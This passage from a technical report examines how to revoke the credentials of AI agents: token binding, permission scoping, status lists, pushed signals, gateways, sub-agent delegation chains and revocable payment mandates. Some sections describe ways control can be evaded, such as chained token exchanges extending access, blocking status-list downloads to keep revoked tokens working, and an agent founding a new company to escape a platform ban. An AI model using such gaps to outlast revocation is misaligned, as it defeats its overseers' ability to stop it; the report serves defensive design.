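Neither method helps if an attacker controls the agent's software, because that software can sign whatever the attacker wants. An attacker with temporary control can also create proofs dated in the future and use them later with the stolen token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just supplied. Key binding does not stop prompt injection either, because the genuine agent signs the request with its own key.

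Key binding still makes revocation easier. If only the agent can use its token, investigators who find misuse know which software to examine and can revoke that agent's credentials without searching for copies elsewhere.

### Limits on task, tool, amount and merchant

Narrow permissions reduce the harm an agent can do before revocation takes effect, but the permissions services offer are often broad. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. An agent that only needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, must have one of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, including some that change data, and the other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services.

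Neither of those permissions contains the other, so "give the agent the least access it needs" has no single answer. Xu found the same problem in about three in ten of the tasks built from Microsoft's table and 3.2% of those built from Google's resource groupings. The tasks come from the structure of the tables, so these rates may not match what agents meet in practice. When six leading models chose from sets of suitable permissions, 22.1% of their choices were riskier than another option on at least one of four measures and safer on none. A platform should therefore not leave the choice to the agent. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

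Ordinary OAuth permissions also specify few details of an action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so the permission also covers a larger sum or another recipient. A newer OAuth extension can specify the exact amount and recipient, but the user then has to approve each call separately.

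Sharma and colleagues propose that each service work out from the user's written task which request to expect. For example, if the task is to pay a quarter of one account's balance from another account, and the first bank signs a statement that the balance is $400, the second bank accepts a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101. On a benchmark the team built, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered requests. The system leaves no permission to revoke once the task is complete. But every service has to run a language model that interprets the task correctly, and the user has to state the task unambiguously.

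Payment tokens already allow tighter limits, because a purchase has a definite price and seller. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification describes a single-use token with a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. The payment processor Adyen requires all these fields. Misuse of a token with a $100 maximum can cost at most $100 at one merchant, however long revocation takes.

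That protection applies to each token separately. An agent that can request a new $100 token for every checkout could spend $10,000 in 100 purchases, each within its limit. To prevent this, the issuer must keep a running total for each principal and refuse new tokens once it reaches a cap. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions as one of the main gaps in current designs for agent authorisation.

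## Getting the revocation to everyone who accepts the credential

Many verifiers check an access token without contacting anyone. Such a self-contained token carries its permissions and expiry time under the issuer's signature, and the verifier needs only the issuer's public key to check them. A revocation has no effect at that verifier until the verifier learns of it. The verifier can ask the issuer about each token, download a list of revoked tokens, receive a signal when the issuer revokes one, or rely on a gateway that every request passes through.

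### What the OAuth revocation requests promise

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines OAuth's standard revocation request, designed for applications that no longer need a token, for example because the user has logged out. The application sends the token to the authorisation server, which checks that it issued the token to that application and then cancels it. A security team that doesn't hold the token cannot use this request.

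Servers must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. Even a server that supports both does not have to notify services that check self-contained tokens themselves. A success code is also weak evidence that a token was revoked, because the server sends the same code when the submitted token was already invalid. If a platform submits a mistyped token, it gets that code while the real token still works.

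*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security team could send to an authorisation server, naming a user. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. Cancelling access tokens is again optional. The server's success code means only that revocation has begun. The server may send a second message when it has finished, but this covers only its own work (stage C0 in the scheme of Liu and colleagues) and includes no receipts from verifiers.

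The request also suits agents poorly because it covers every session the user has open. Stopping 10 million agents this way would take 10 million requests to each authorisation server they all use, and would log 10 million people out of their other applications. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

### Asking the issuer at each use

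The most direct method is introspection, in which the verifier asks the issuer whether a token is still good. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, sets out the procedure:

1. The agent presents its token to the verifier.
2. The verifier sends the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection, along with credentials of its own. Without that requirement, an attacker could submit guesses until one turned out to be valid.
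3. The issuer checks the token's expiry and signature, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether this verifier may accept it.
4. The issuer replies that the token is active or inactive. For an active token it can add the permissions and the user's name. For an inactive one it should give no reason.

If a verifier uses introspection to check a token every time it is presented, a revoked token fails at its next use. Deochake's comparison of revocation methods lists a revocation window of 15 to 60 minutes for introspection, but that is the lifetime of a typical access token.

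Introspection requires one query for every act, or about 167,000 a second for the platform with 10 million agents. Verifiers can reduce this by storing each reply. If every agent calls the same service once a minute, storing replies for five minutes cuts the load to about 33,000 queries a second. The reduction is smaller if agents move between services. With stored replies, a revoked token may also keep working for another five minutes. Five-minute tokens have the same worst case and need as many renewals as this approach needs queries, so storing replies for that long gives up most of the advantage of introspection.

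Introspection also shows the issuer which services each agent uses and when. If a clinic and then a pharmacy check an agent's token, the issuer learns something about the user's health.

When the issuer is unreachable, the verifier must either fail open, accepting tokens it cannot check, or fail closed, refusing them. Richer's standard leaves that choice to others. If all verifiers failed closed during a 15-minute outage, they would refuse 150 million acts. With hour-long tokens that verifiers check themselves, the same outage would lead to about 19 million refusals.

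### Downloading a status list

A status list lets the verifier check a credential without revealing which one it is checking. The issuer assigns each credential a numbered place in a list of bits, and writes that number and the list's web address into the credential. A 0 means valid and a 1 means revoked. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the list. The verifier downloads it, checks the signature and looks up the credential's bit.

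The two main specifications are W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024) and *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026). The default list in the W3C specification has 131,072 entries and takes up 16 KB, or a few hundred bytes after compression if only a handful of credentials are revoked. *Token Status List* gives OAuth access tokens as an example use and was in the Internet Engineering Task Force's final editing queue in November 2026.

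A revocation list of 10 million one-bit entries takes 1.25 MB uncompressed. If the issuer has revoked a random 1% of them, no lossless method could compress the list below about 0.1 MB on average, because each entry carries only about 0.081 bits of information. If 100,000 verifiers each fetched a list of that size once a minute, they would download about 170 MB a second in total. The compression that Looker and colleagues use produces a list of 135.4 KB, which raises the total to about 230 MB a second.

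| Share of 10 million entries revoked, at random | Compressed size | Load if 100,000 verifiers fetch it every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.8 KB | 6 MB a second |
| 1% | 135.4 KB | 230 MB a second |
| 10% | 672.9 KB | 1.1 GB a second |
| 50% | 1.2 MB | 2.1 GB a second |
| 100% | 1.2 KB | 2 MB a second |

Compression shortens long runs of identical bits. If an order revokes every agent, the list becomes one long run of 1s and compresses to almost nothing. If it revokes half the agents, scattered across the list, few long runs remain, and the load rises to nine times its level when 1% are revoked. This would happen during an emergency, so the issuer needs capacity for 2.1 GB a second even if it normally serves a tenth of that.

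If the same half of the agents had adjacent entries, the list would again compress to about a kilobyte. But Looker and colleagues recommend random positions, because neighbouring entries that change together show that the credentials are related. An issuer that expects to revoke by group has to weigh that leak against the extra traffic that random positions create.

The traffic is manageable. A content delivery network can serve copies of the list because the issuer's signature protects it wherever it is stored. A verifier that downloads 135.4 KB every minute uses about 200 MB a day, which is trivial for an email provider but wasteful for a shop that sees one agent a week. Such a shop can fetch the list only when an agent turns up.

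The delay can be longer than the interval between downloads. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every minute and revokes a token just after publishing one. A verifier that downloads the old list just before the next one appears, and keeps it for a minute, will accept the token for almost two minutes. The verifier can cut the delay to about one minute by timing its downloads to the publication schedule, but if all 100,000 verifiers do so, their requests arrive together.

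A verifier that can't download a new revocation list can keep using its last one until the expiry time the issuer set. If that is an hour away, anyone who can block the download can keep a revoked token working for up to an hour.

The issuer cannot see which credential a verifier is checking, but the list still reveals some information. Anyone who downloads it regularly can see the revocation rate change, so a mass revocation would be public within minutes. A merchant that has recorded an agent's number can also keep checking that agent's status. Marking suspensions separately reveals more and doubles the list's uncompressed size, because each entry needs two bits instead of one.

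The figure of 10 million entries is also based on one credential per agent. If each agent got a new token every hour, and each token took a new entry, the issuer would have to add 10 million entries an hour. Status lists are better suited to credentials that last for days, such as mandates and identity credentials.

### Receiving a pushed signal

The issuer can notify verifiers of a revocation instead of waiting for them to ask. The Shared Signals Framework is an OpenID Foundation standard for sending security events between companies, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, such as the end of a user's session. The issuer signs the event and either pushes it to the verifier or holds it until the verifier next asks (polling). The verifier checks the signature and acknowledges the event. It also has to make its own systems refuse the credential.

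Liu and colleagues tested push and polling delivery with Keycloak. One receiver got its event by push, and its gateway rejected all 225 test calls. A gateway whose receiver used polling kept accepting calls until the receiver polled, then rejected all later calls. Polling could not recover a pushed event that the receiver had acknowledged but failed to pass on.

A separate repair route can help when some of the issuer's own deliveries are suppressed. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways with 20% of those deliveries suppressed and found that push with an independent repair route let through 0.88 revoked calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for polling a shared log. At 50% suppression, the repair method let through 1.66 but needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the limit of 8.1 that the team had set beforehand. The log needed 6.0 messages. The models are simplified, so the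 ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

Push creates little traffic until a credential is revoked. If each agent has tokens at five services, revoking one agent takes five signals, and revoking all 10 million separately takes 50 million. Sending those within a minute would require about 830,000 signals a second. A single event naming the whole platform would need only 100,000 signals, one per verifier, provided each verifier can tell which credentials the event covers.

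The issuer must know which five services an agent uses to send signals only to those five. This reveals less than introspection, which also shows the time of each visit. The issuer could avoid keeping a record of those services by sending every event to all 100,000 verifiers, but then each verifier would learn about agents it has never dealt with.

If the network fails, a verifier that relies on push alone may not detect that it has missed a revocation, because it also receives nothing when no credential has been revoked.

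### Microsoft's experience with pushed signals

Microsoft runs a large system of this kind, called continuous access evaluation. Its login service, Entra ID, notifies services such as Exchange email and SharePoint file storage when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's refresh tokens. The service then rejects the user's access token, even though it has not expired, and instructs the application to go back to Entra ID instead of retrying the same token.

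Microsoft aims to respond to these events in near real time but documents a delay of up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day. Restoring access is also slow. If an administrator disables a user and immediately re-enables the account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise that the account is enabled, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

The security company ERNW measured the delays in Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Most revocations reached SharePoint and Teams in 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to 5 minutes. Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to many Microsoft services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, which is too few to establish a worst case. The documented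 15 minutes is therefore the safer figure to plan with when the requirement is 5 minutes.

Rules about network location took effect immediately in every measurement. The service already holds the list of permitted addresses and checks each request against it, so it doesn't have to wait for a message. An agent platform could do the same by giving verifiers its limits in advance, such as the addresses its agents may call from.

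Only 33 (4.5%) of the 740 Microsoft services that ERNW could check supported the system. These include the main email, file and chat services, so they probably handle much more than 4.5% of the requests that office agents make. But ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and cryptographic keys. Companies outside Microsoft also have no public way to connect their own services.

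Even when a service supports revocation signals, the application also has to request a token that responds to them. Insinuator reports that Microsoft's own applications often don't. A thief with a stolen refresh token could request one that doesn't respond to them, unless the refresh token is tied to a device. An agent platform should make the issuer refuse to grant such tokens.

Microsoft also lets tokens that respond to signals last up to 28 hours, reasoning that revocation no longer depends on expiry. This is risky if some signals get lost. In the earlier example, where 5% of requests go to verifiers that never get the notice, a revoked agent would keep its authority for about 43 minutes on average with 28-hour tokens, compared with 2.4 minutes with hour-long ones. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued the longer tokens, and administrators can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes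 by setting how often users must sign in.

The system can also cover software that runs under its own identity, as many agents do. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes a connector whose long-running jobs fail if an administrator disables or deletes the connector's identity partway through.

### Routing every call through a gateway

A credential gateway keeps the real credentials away from the agent. The agent holds only a credential for the gateway and sends every request there. The gateway checks that the agent is allowed to make the request, adds the real access token or password, and forwards the request to the service. To cut the agent off, the operator changes one record at the gateway. The services don't need to take part or know an agent is involved, so this works even with old software that supports none of the standards above.

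With one gateway, the next request fails as soon as the record changes. But a platform handling 167,000 requests a second would need many gateways and would have to get the revocation to all of them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, half of the gateways failed at this step. Updating a few hundred gateways under one operator is still easier than updating 100,000 independent verifiers.

Using a gateway gives the least privacy of any method here, because the gateway can usually read the content of each request as well as its destination. The method fails closed by design. If the gateway goes down, its agents stop because they have no other credentials to use.

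The gateway must also log in to each service on the agent's behalf. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. South notes that the protocol does not yet fully standardise this second login. Developers often write their own code for it. Each such connection needs its own revocation test, because a real credential leaked from the gateway still works after the operator blocks the agent.

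### Revocation checks in web browsers

Web browsers have tried most of these methods over the past 25 years. At first, certificate authorities published lists of revoked certificates, which grew too large. For 10 million credentials with 1% revoked, Looker and colleagues put the size of a list of identifiers at 1.5 MB, about 11 times that of their status list, which uses a row of bits instead. Browsers then began checking each certificate with the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which works much like introspection. This slowed down pages and revealed to the authority which sites people visited.

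The main problem was what a browser should do when a revocation check got no answer. An authority's server might be down, or a hotel's Wi-Fi might block everything until the guest had logged in. A browser that failed closed, refusing to connect without an answer, would have made working websites unreachable, and users would have blamed the browser. Most browsers therefore failed open and connected anyway. But a thief who impersonates a website with a stolen key usually controls part of the victim's connection, and can block the check so that the browser accepts the revoked certificate. Chrome stopped making these checks by default in 2012 and relied instead on a short list of important revocations that Google sent to it.

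A website can instead fetch a recent signed OCSP answer and present it with its certificate, a method called stapling. This avoids the extra query and the privacy leak, but the answer may be somewhat out of date. An agent could likewise present a recent signed status list with its credential. The verifier would have to refuse agents that don't present one, since a revoked agent would otherwise leave it out.

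CRLite, which Mozilla turned on in desktop Firefox in 2025, made it practical to send browsers nearly all revocations. Its original design uses Bloom filters, compact structures that match every member of a set but also some non-members. The first filter holds the revoked certificates. Because public logs record the certificates that browsers accept, Mozilla can find every valid certificate that the first filter wrongly matches and put those in a second filter. It then corrects the second filter's mistakes with a third, and continues until none remain. Firefox downloads the filters and checks certificates on the user's computer, so a check needs no connection and reveals nothing about the user's browsing.

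An agent platform could build such a filter too, since its issuers know every credential they have granted. But the filter can't reliably be used to check credentials issued after it was made, and Firefox receives its updates hours apart. A platform with a five-minute target would need much more frequent updates, and then an ordinary status list is simpler.

Agent credentials raise the same problem with failed checks that browser makers faced. If verifiers must contact the issuer for every purchase, merchants will be tempted to fail open, accepting credentials they cannot check, the first time an outage costs them sales. A merchant that stores a recent revocation list can keep selling for a few minutes during an outage, and the list's expiry time limits how long an attacker can benefit from blocking an update.

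### Choosing a method for each use

Most platforms will need more than one method. Push signals are fast but can fail unnoticed, so a verifier that receives them should also download a status list or accept only short-lived tokens. A small merchant that will never set up a signal connection can rely on short expiry alone, or on heartbeats if the agent's credentials support them.

| Method | Delay after the issuer records the revocation | If the verifier loses contact | Suitable use |
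|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection, without stored replies | Until the agent's next request | It must refuse every token or accept some revoked ones | Infrequent acts that could do great harm, such as large transfers or deleting a database |
| Status list, published and fetched every minute | Up to about two minutes | It uses the old list until that expires | Mandates and other credentials that last for days and that many unrelated verifiers accept |
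| Pushed signal | Seconds to minutes, or up to 15 minutes by Microsoft's documentation | It may not notice, and accepts revoked tokens until they expire | Large email, file and payment services that handle most of the agents' requests |
| Credential gateway | Seconds, once every gateway has the change | Agents behind the gateway stop | A company's internal tools, and older services that cannot check revocation |

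## Withdrawing authority passed to sub-agents and signed purchase mandates

An agent often delegates part of its work to sub-agents, which need their own authority. For example, a user might ask a planning agent to arrange a trip, and the planner might have one sub-agent book the hotel and another book the flights. If the user withdraws the planner's authority, the sub-agents should lose theirs too, but the usual methods of delegation do not guarantee this.

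### How authority outlives the token it came from

In OAuth, delegation usually works through token exchange. The planner's token goes to the authorisation server, which returns a new, narrower token for the sub-agent. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposes standard fields for recording the delegation chain in such tokens.

A signed delegation chain needs no server. The planner signs a statement giving the sub-agent part of the planner's authority, the sub-agent can sign another for a third agent, and the verifier checks every signature back to the user. This works well between companies, but the verifier also has to find out whether anyone has revoked a link in the chain. *AAP* (2026), an individual draft at the IETF, combines signed delegation statements with revocation notices that must reach other organisations within a set time.

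Token exchange is a single event, and the OAuth standard for it leaves each operator to decide whether revoking the original token also revokes the new one. Suppose it doesn't, and a sub-agent exchanges the planner's token at 11:59 for one that lasts an hour. If the user revokes the planner's token at noon, the sub-agent can still work until 12:59. If it can exchange its own token at 12:58 for another one-hour token, the next agent can work until 13:58, and further exchanges can extend access indefinitely.

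An issuer can prevent this by not letting a derived token outlast the token it came from, and by refusing an exchange if anyone has revoked a token further up the chain. Deochake's heartbeats have a similar effect because every agent below a stopped parent loses its signal.

Revoking an agent's token does not always stop work the agent has already started, because a service may not check the token again before acting. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, describes an agent that has queued a job and made a reservation with a provider. Even after the controller cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit, a remote worker can still pick up the job and turn the reservation into a purchase.

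### Revoking one link with VERA

Revoking everything below a withdrawn delegation can stop agents that are still needed. Suppose a company delegates authority to a travel agent A and an events agent B. Both delegate to the same booking agent C, which delegates to a payment agent D. If the company withdraws A's delegation to C and revokes everything below it, C and D stop, even though B still needs them.

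Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking only the link. C can still trace its authority to the company through B, so C and D keep working. Let G be the graph, e the withdrawn link and reach(G) the set of agents that someone can reach from the company by following arrows. The agents that lose their authority are:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "leaving out", so T(e) contains the agents that the company could reach before the withdrawal but not after it.

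The same formula identifies agents that other methods miss. If A were C's only source of authority and D ran at another company, withdrawing A's delegation should stop both C and D. A revocation that covers only the first company's systems would stop C but leave D running.

When people withdraw several links at once, software must calculate the combined effect. Withdrawing only A's link to C stops no agents, because C still has authority through B's link. The same is true if only B's link is withdrawn. Software that checks each withdrawal separately and then combines the results would stop no agents, even though C and D have lost all their authority. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches tested. The error is most likely in an emergency, when people withdraw many links together.

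A verifier can check whether an agent has been cut off without contacting a central server. Each company signs the delegations its agents make, and each agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted. If someone leaves out a delegation to make a working agent look cut off, the two sets of records no longer match.

For their main test, the team ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Thirteen of the 25 contained an agent with more than one source of authority. The team then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link. Revoking the whole subtree was right in 35.7% of them. Revoking only within one organisation was right in 49.0%, but missed agents in all 880 cases where the effect should have crossed to another organisation.

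VERA's perfect score shows only that the software works as intended, because its formula also defines the right answer. The failure rates of the other methods depend on workflows the team designed. Of 18 suitable graphs from other developers' LangGraph applications, 8 contained an agent with several sources of authority. Shared agents therefore seem common enough to matter, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

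Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took 0.46 seconds. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of agents, a single graph of 10 million agents would take nearly 40 minutes, so a large platform should keep a separate graph for each principal where it can.

VERA is suited to ending a delegation, but not to stopping a compromised agent. If an attacker controls C, the operator has to revoke C itself, even if others rely on it. The formula also assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it gives the wrong answer when an agent needs two approvals. Finally, it determines only who should lose authority, not how verifiers receive that decision.

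### Accounting for work already under way

When C keeps its authority from B, it may still hold jobs that A gave it, and those jobs should not continue just because C does. Zhu and Wang address this with a procedure they call root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the source of the authority being withdrawn. The procedure aims to prove that nothing more can happen under that authority, while work under other authority continues.

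1. **The cut.** The issuer permanently records that the old authority has ended and grants nothing more under it. The record includes a fixed list of the messages that agents or services had already sent under that authority and that need accounting for.
2. **The barriers.** Each provider that could carry out an action, such as a hotel's booking system, learns of the cut and writes a barrier into its own log. After that point it refuses any request that relies on the old authority. For requests it accepted earlier and that were still open, it signs a receipt. Each provider compares requests only with its own barrier, so the providers' clocks need not agree.
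3. **Reassignment.** If other authority is enough for a job, the system can check that authority afresh and move the job to it, without widening what the job may do. A job that needed both sources of authority has to stop.
4. **Messages in transit.** Every message on the list has its own number. A named recipient must have accepted it, a barrier must have refused it, or it must have expired. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicated one would cancel out.
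5. **The verdict.** The result is "quiescent" if all the evidence is complete, "not quiescent" if something is known to be still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns a missing answer into success.

The barriers are necessary because the cut alone does not stop a job that a provider already holds. In two of the team's test runs, a program cancelled a task and received an acknowledgement, but the scheduled action still went through. It also went through in a run with a cut and no barrier. In two runs with both a cut and a barrier, the provider's side refused the action.

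These runs are among only 17 test cases, all on a local system with no real providers. The "actions" were harmless records in a file. A second program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the team had altered to look consistent. The tests support the logic of the procedure, but they don't show that an email service or a hotel chain would install a barrier or sign receipts.

That cooperation matters because a single provider that can neither list its outstanding work nor enforce a barrier leaves the verdict indeterminate. Suppose each provider has a 99.99% chance of supplying complete evidence, independently of the others. An agent that uses five providers would get a definite verdict 99.95% of the time. For an order that covers 100,000 verifiers, each with the same 99.99% chance, the probability of a definite verdict falls to about 1 in 22,000. A platform-wide report should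 therefore give a separate verdict for each principal or provider, since a single verdict would almost always be "indeterminate".

### What a purchase mandate contains

A mandate is also delegated authority, but it can pass between companies that have no other connection. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides it into a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Older articles describe version 0.1's Intent, Cart and Payment mandates.

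Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed one approves a particular purchase.

| AP2 mandate | Who signs it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user, or an agent platform that verifiers trust, after the user approves | The acceptable items and merchants |
| Open Payment Mandate | The same | The amount, total budget, payees, payment methods, dates, and how often the agent may pay |
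| Closed Checkout and Payment Mandates | The agent, if it holds open mandates; otherwise the user or trusted platform | One basket at one merchant, and the payment for it |

The expiry time is an optional field in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, and the example there lasts one hour. AP2 advises using the shortest workable expiry, but that helps little with long tasks. The same page shows how to allow up to 12 monthly payments, which requires a mandate that lasts most of a year. If the user changes their mind in the second month, ten payments remain.

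Version 0.2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Withdrawal is simpler for now because each open mandate names the key of a single agent.

Mastercard's equivalent is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes it as a draft (version 0.1) that links layers of signed credentials to show that an agent stayed within what a person delegated. According to Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs the first layer, which ties the user's identity to a card and lasts about a year. The user signs the second, which sets limits on the purchase, including the amount. The agent signs the third when it acts.

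A user who cancels one purchase needs to withdraw only the second layer. If a thief has taken the user's signing key, the card issuer has to withdraw the first layer, and every instruction that depends on it should then fail.

### Withdrawing a mandate before it expires

A signature proves that the user approved a mandate, and it stays mathematically valid after the user withdraws that approval. Deleting the agent's copy is not enough to prevent a purchase if another copy exists and someone can still use the agent's key. A verifier therefore has to check the mandate's current status, or someone has to refuse the payment.

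Version 0.2 of AP2 does not require verifiers to check whether a mandate has been withdrawn. AP2's *Agent Authorization* tells them to check the signatures, confirm that the agent has not changed the agreed values, and test the purchase against each limit. No standard error message covers a withdrawn mandate. Revocation was also a weakness in version 0.1, which BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* criticised because removing an agent meant updating a list at every payment processor by hand.

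AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates. But a user may want to withdraw a mandate because the agent has gone wrong, so withdrawal shouldn't depend on it. If the user signed in a separate wallet, that wallet could offer a cancel button, although this is outside AP2's scope.

The simplest way to add a status check is to put a pointer to a status list in the mandate. OID4Pay's *SD-JWT VC mandate*, from a small payment project, has one. AP2 permits such extra fields, but a verifier that doesn't recognise the pointer may ignore it and accept a withdrawn mandate.

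A new limit would be safer than a new field because AP2 verifiers must refuse a mandate that contains a limit they do not recognise. AP2 lets anyone define a type of limit and how to check it. If someone defined a limit such as "valid only while this list shows the mandate as active", merchants with old software would refuse mandates that contained it. The definition should also prevent the agent from hiding the limit, because AP2 lets agents withhold parts of a mandate for privacy. However, these mandates would not work anywhere until merchants and payment companies updated their software.

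Refusing a withdrawn mandate at payment involves fewer participants. If the user tells the AP2 credential provider that the mandate is withdrawn, the provider can refuse to release a payment credential, even if the merchant doesn't know about the withdrawal. AP2 already requires whoever enforces a budget to add up earlier payments under the same mandate. A provider that keeps this running total can easily mark the mandate as withdrawn in the same record.

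In Verifiable Intent, Mastercard and the card issuer are in a similar position, because a card payment needs their approval. They can decline a payment if the user's revocation order has reached them and they can match the payment to the mandate. Declining new payments does not address those they have already approved.

Refusing the payment protects the user's money but does not cancel the order. The merchant may have already accepted the Checkout Mandate, packed the goods and turned away another buyer. The user should therefore withdraw both mandates, and the merchant needs separate notice.

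### When the principal may still have to pay

Under the law of agency, an agent who no longer has any authority can still bind the principal through apparent authority. This arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Telling only the agent to stop does not change that belief.

In the English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jewellery shop had regularly paid for goods that the shop's manager ordered. The manager left the job, ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay, because the supplier had no notice that the manager had left.

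A signed mandate gives the merchant an even clearer reason to believe the agent has authority. Its paper equivalent is a written power of attorney. Under section 172 of the German Civil Code, if an agent shows someone this document, the authority lasts until the principal gets it back or has it declared void. Section 173 removes this protection from anyone who knew, or should have known, that the authority had ended. A user cannot get back every copy of a digital mandate, so public notice would have to end the authority instead.

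An AI agent is not a legal person, and courts may treat it as the user's tool rather than a legal agent. The user could still be bound because the merchant relied on what the user signed. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not whether the authority was legally valid or who is responsible. They also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case concerned a company's own chatbot, so it offers limited guidance on a consumer's shopping agent.

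### Using a time-stamped registry to divide the loss

Under US Regulation E, which covers debit cards and many bank transfers, a consumer who gives someone access to an account has authorised that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The rule refers to a person, so it is unclear how it applies to software, but a similar rule could work for mandates.

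Suppose a registry records each withdrawal with the time, gives the user a signed receipt, and publishes a new status list every minute. Merchants agree to use a list no more than two minutes old. The parties could then divide losses as follows:

| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The merchant accepted the order before the registry recorded the withdrawal | The principal |
| The merchant accepted it afterwards, but its list was recent enough and did not yet show the withdrawal | The principal, or the agent platform if it has agreed to cover this |
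| The merchant accepted it afterwards without checking, or with an older list | The merchant |
| The registry recorded the withdrawal but left it out of the next list | The registry |

For example, a user withdraws a mandate for $95 shoes at 12:00:10. The list published at 12:00:00 shows the mandate as active, and the one published at 12:01:00 shows it as withdrawn. If the merchant accepts the order at 12:01:30 using the first list, the user has to pay for the shoes or return them. After 12:02:00 the first list is too old to use, so the merchant bears the loss on any later order.

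The times of withdrawal and acceptance need to come from someone with no stake in the sale. A user who regrets a purchase might backdate a withdrawal, and a merchant might backdate an acceptance. The registry's receipt guards against backdating by the user. AP2 receipts include their creation time, but the merchant or its payment processor enters it, so the card network's record of when the payment request arrived is better evidence. AP2 also allows extra fields in receipts, so the merchant could state which status list it used.

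The registry needs to store only a number, a status and a time for each mandate, not what is being bought. According to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*, Verifiable Intent releases only the minimum transaction details to each party. Storing whole mandates in the registry would undo this.

This division of losses binds only those who agree to it, for example through a card network's rules. A merchant outside the scheme could argue that it had never heard of the registry. That argument is weaker if the mandate includes the words "valid only while the registry lists it as active", because a merchant who reads them cannot reasonably rely on the signature alone. A court might still side with the merchant, especially if the condition appeared only in code that nobody at the merchant would read. A statute could settle the matter by treating publication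 in the registry as notice to everyone.

The two-minute allowance costs little when one user cancels a pair of shoes. But if one in every 1,000 acts on the platform with 10 million agents is a purchase averaging $50, the agents place $500,000 of orders a minute. Merchants could then accept up to $1 million of orders in the two minutes after a platform-wide withdrawal. Many principals would still want their goods, but the others would be paying for a delay in a withdrawal they didn't request. The platform is better placed to bear that loss because it can insure against it and reduce it by paying for faster updates.

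## Issuing credentials so that one order covers a whole model or platform

A fault in a language model can affect hundreds of thousands of agents at once, and revoking their credentials one at a time would take as many orders. An issuer can avoid this by granting credentials in a hierarchy, so that revoking one credential near the top disables every credential below it.

### How a hierarchy of issuers works

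Website certificates already work this way. For agents, the steps could be as follows:

1. A root issuer, such as a card network, signs a certificate for each agent platform. It contains the platform's name and public key.
2. The platform signs a certificate for each group of its agents, such as all those that run on one version of a model.
3. The platform uses the group's key to sign a short-lived certificate for each agent.
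4. The agent presents all three certificates to a verifier, which already has the root's public key. The verifier uses that key to check the platform's certificate, then uses the key in each certificate to check the next one down. It also confirms that nobody has revoked any of them.

If the root revokes the platform's certificate, verification fails for all 10 million of the platform's agents, even though their own certificates are still valid. Each verifier needs only one signal to reject them all. The root's key needs strong protection because a thief could use it to authorise false platforms.

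The hierarchy also needs rules about who may certify whom. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a design in which agents can certify only other agents, so an agent cannot set up a new company to escape an order against its platform. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) let each issuer certify only its own organisation's agents. In their simulation, this rule blocked every request that used a certificate from the wrong organisation's issuer. The rule does not stop another platform from taking in a banned agent under that platform's name.

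Nguyen and Husain's design has no root. Each organisation runs its own issuer, exchanges public keys with its partners and keeps its own revocation list. They simulated an attack from a compromised partner 75 times. Without revocation, the attack failed in 37% of trials, because the receiving agent's model happened to refuse, compared with 93% with revocation. Of the remaining five trials, one was a clear failure of the defence, and the language models that graded the results returned no verdict on the other four.

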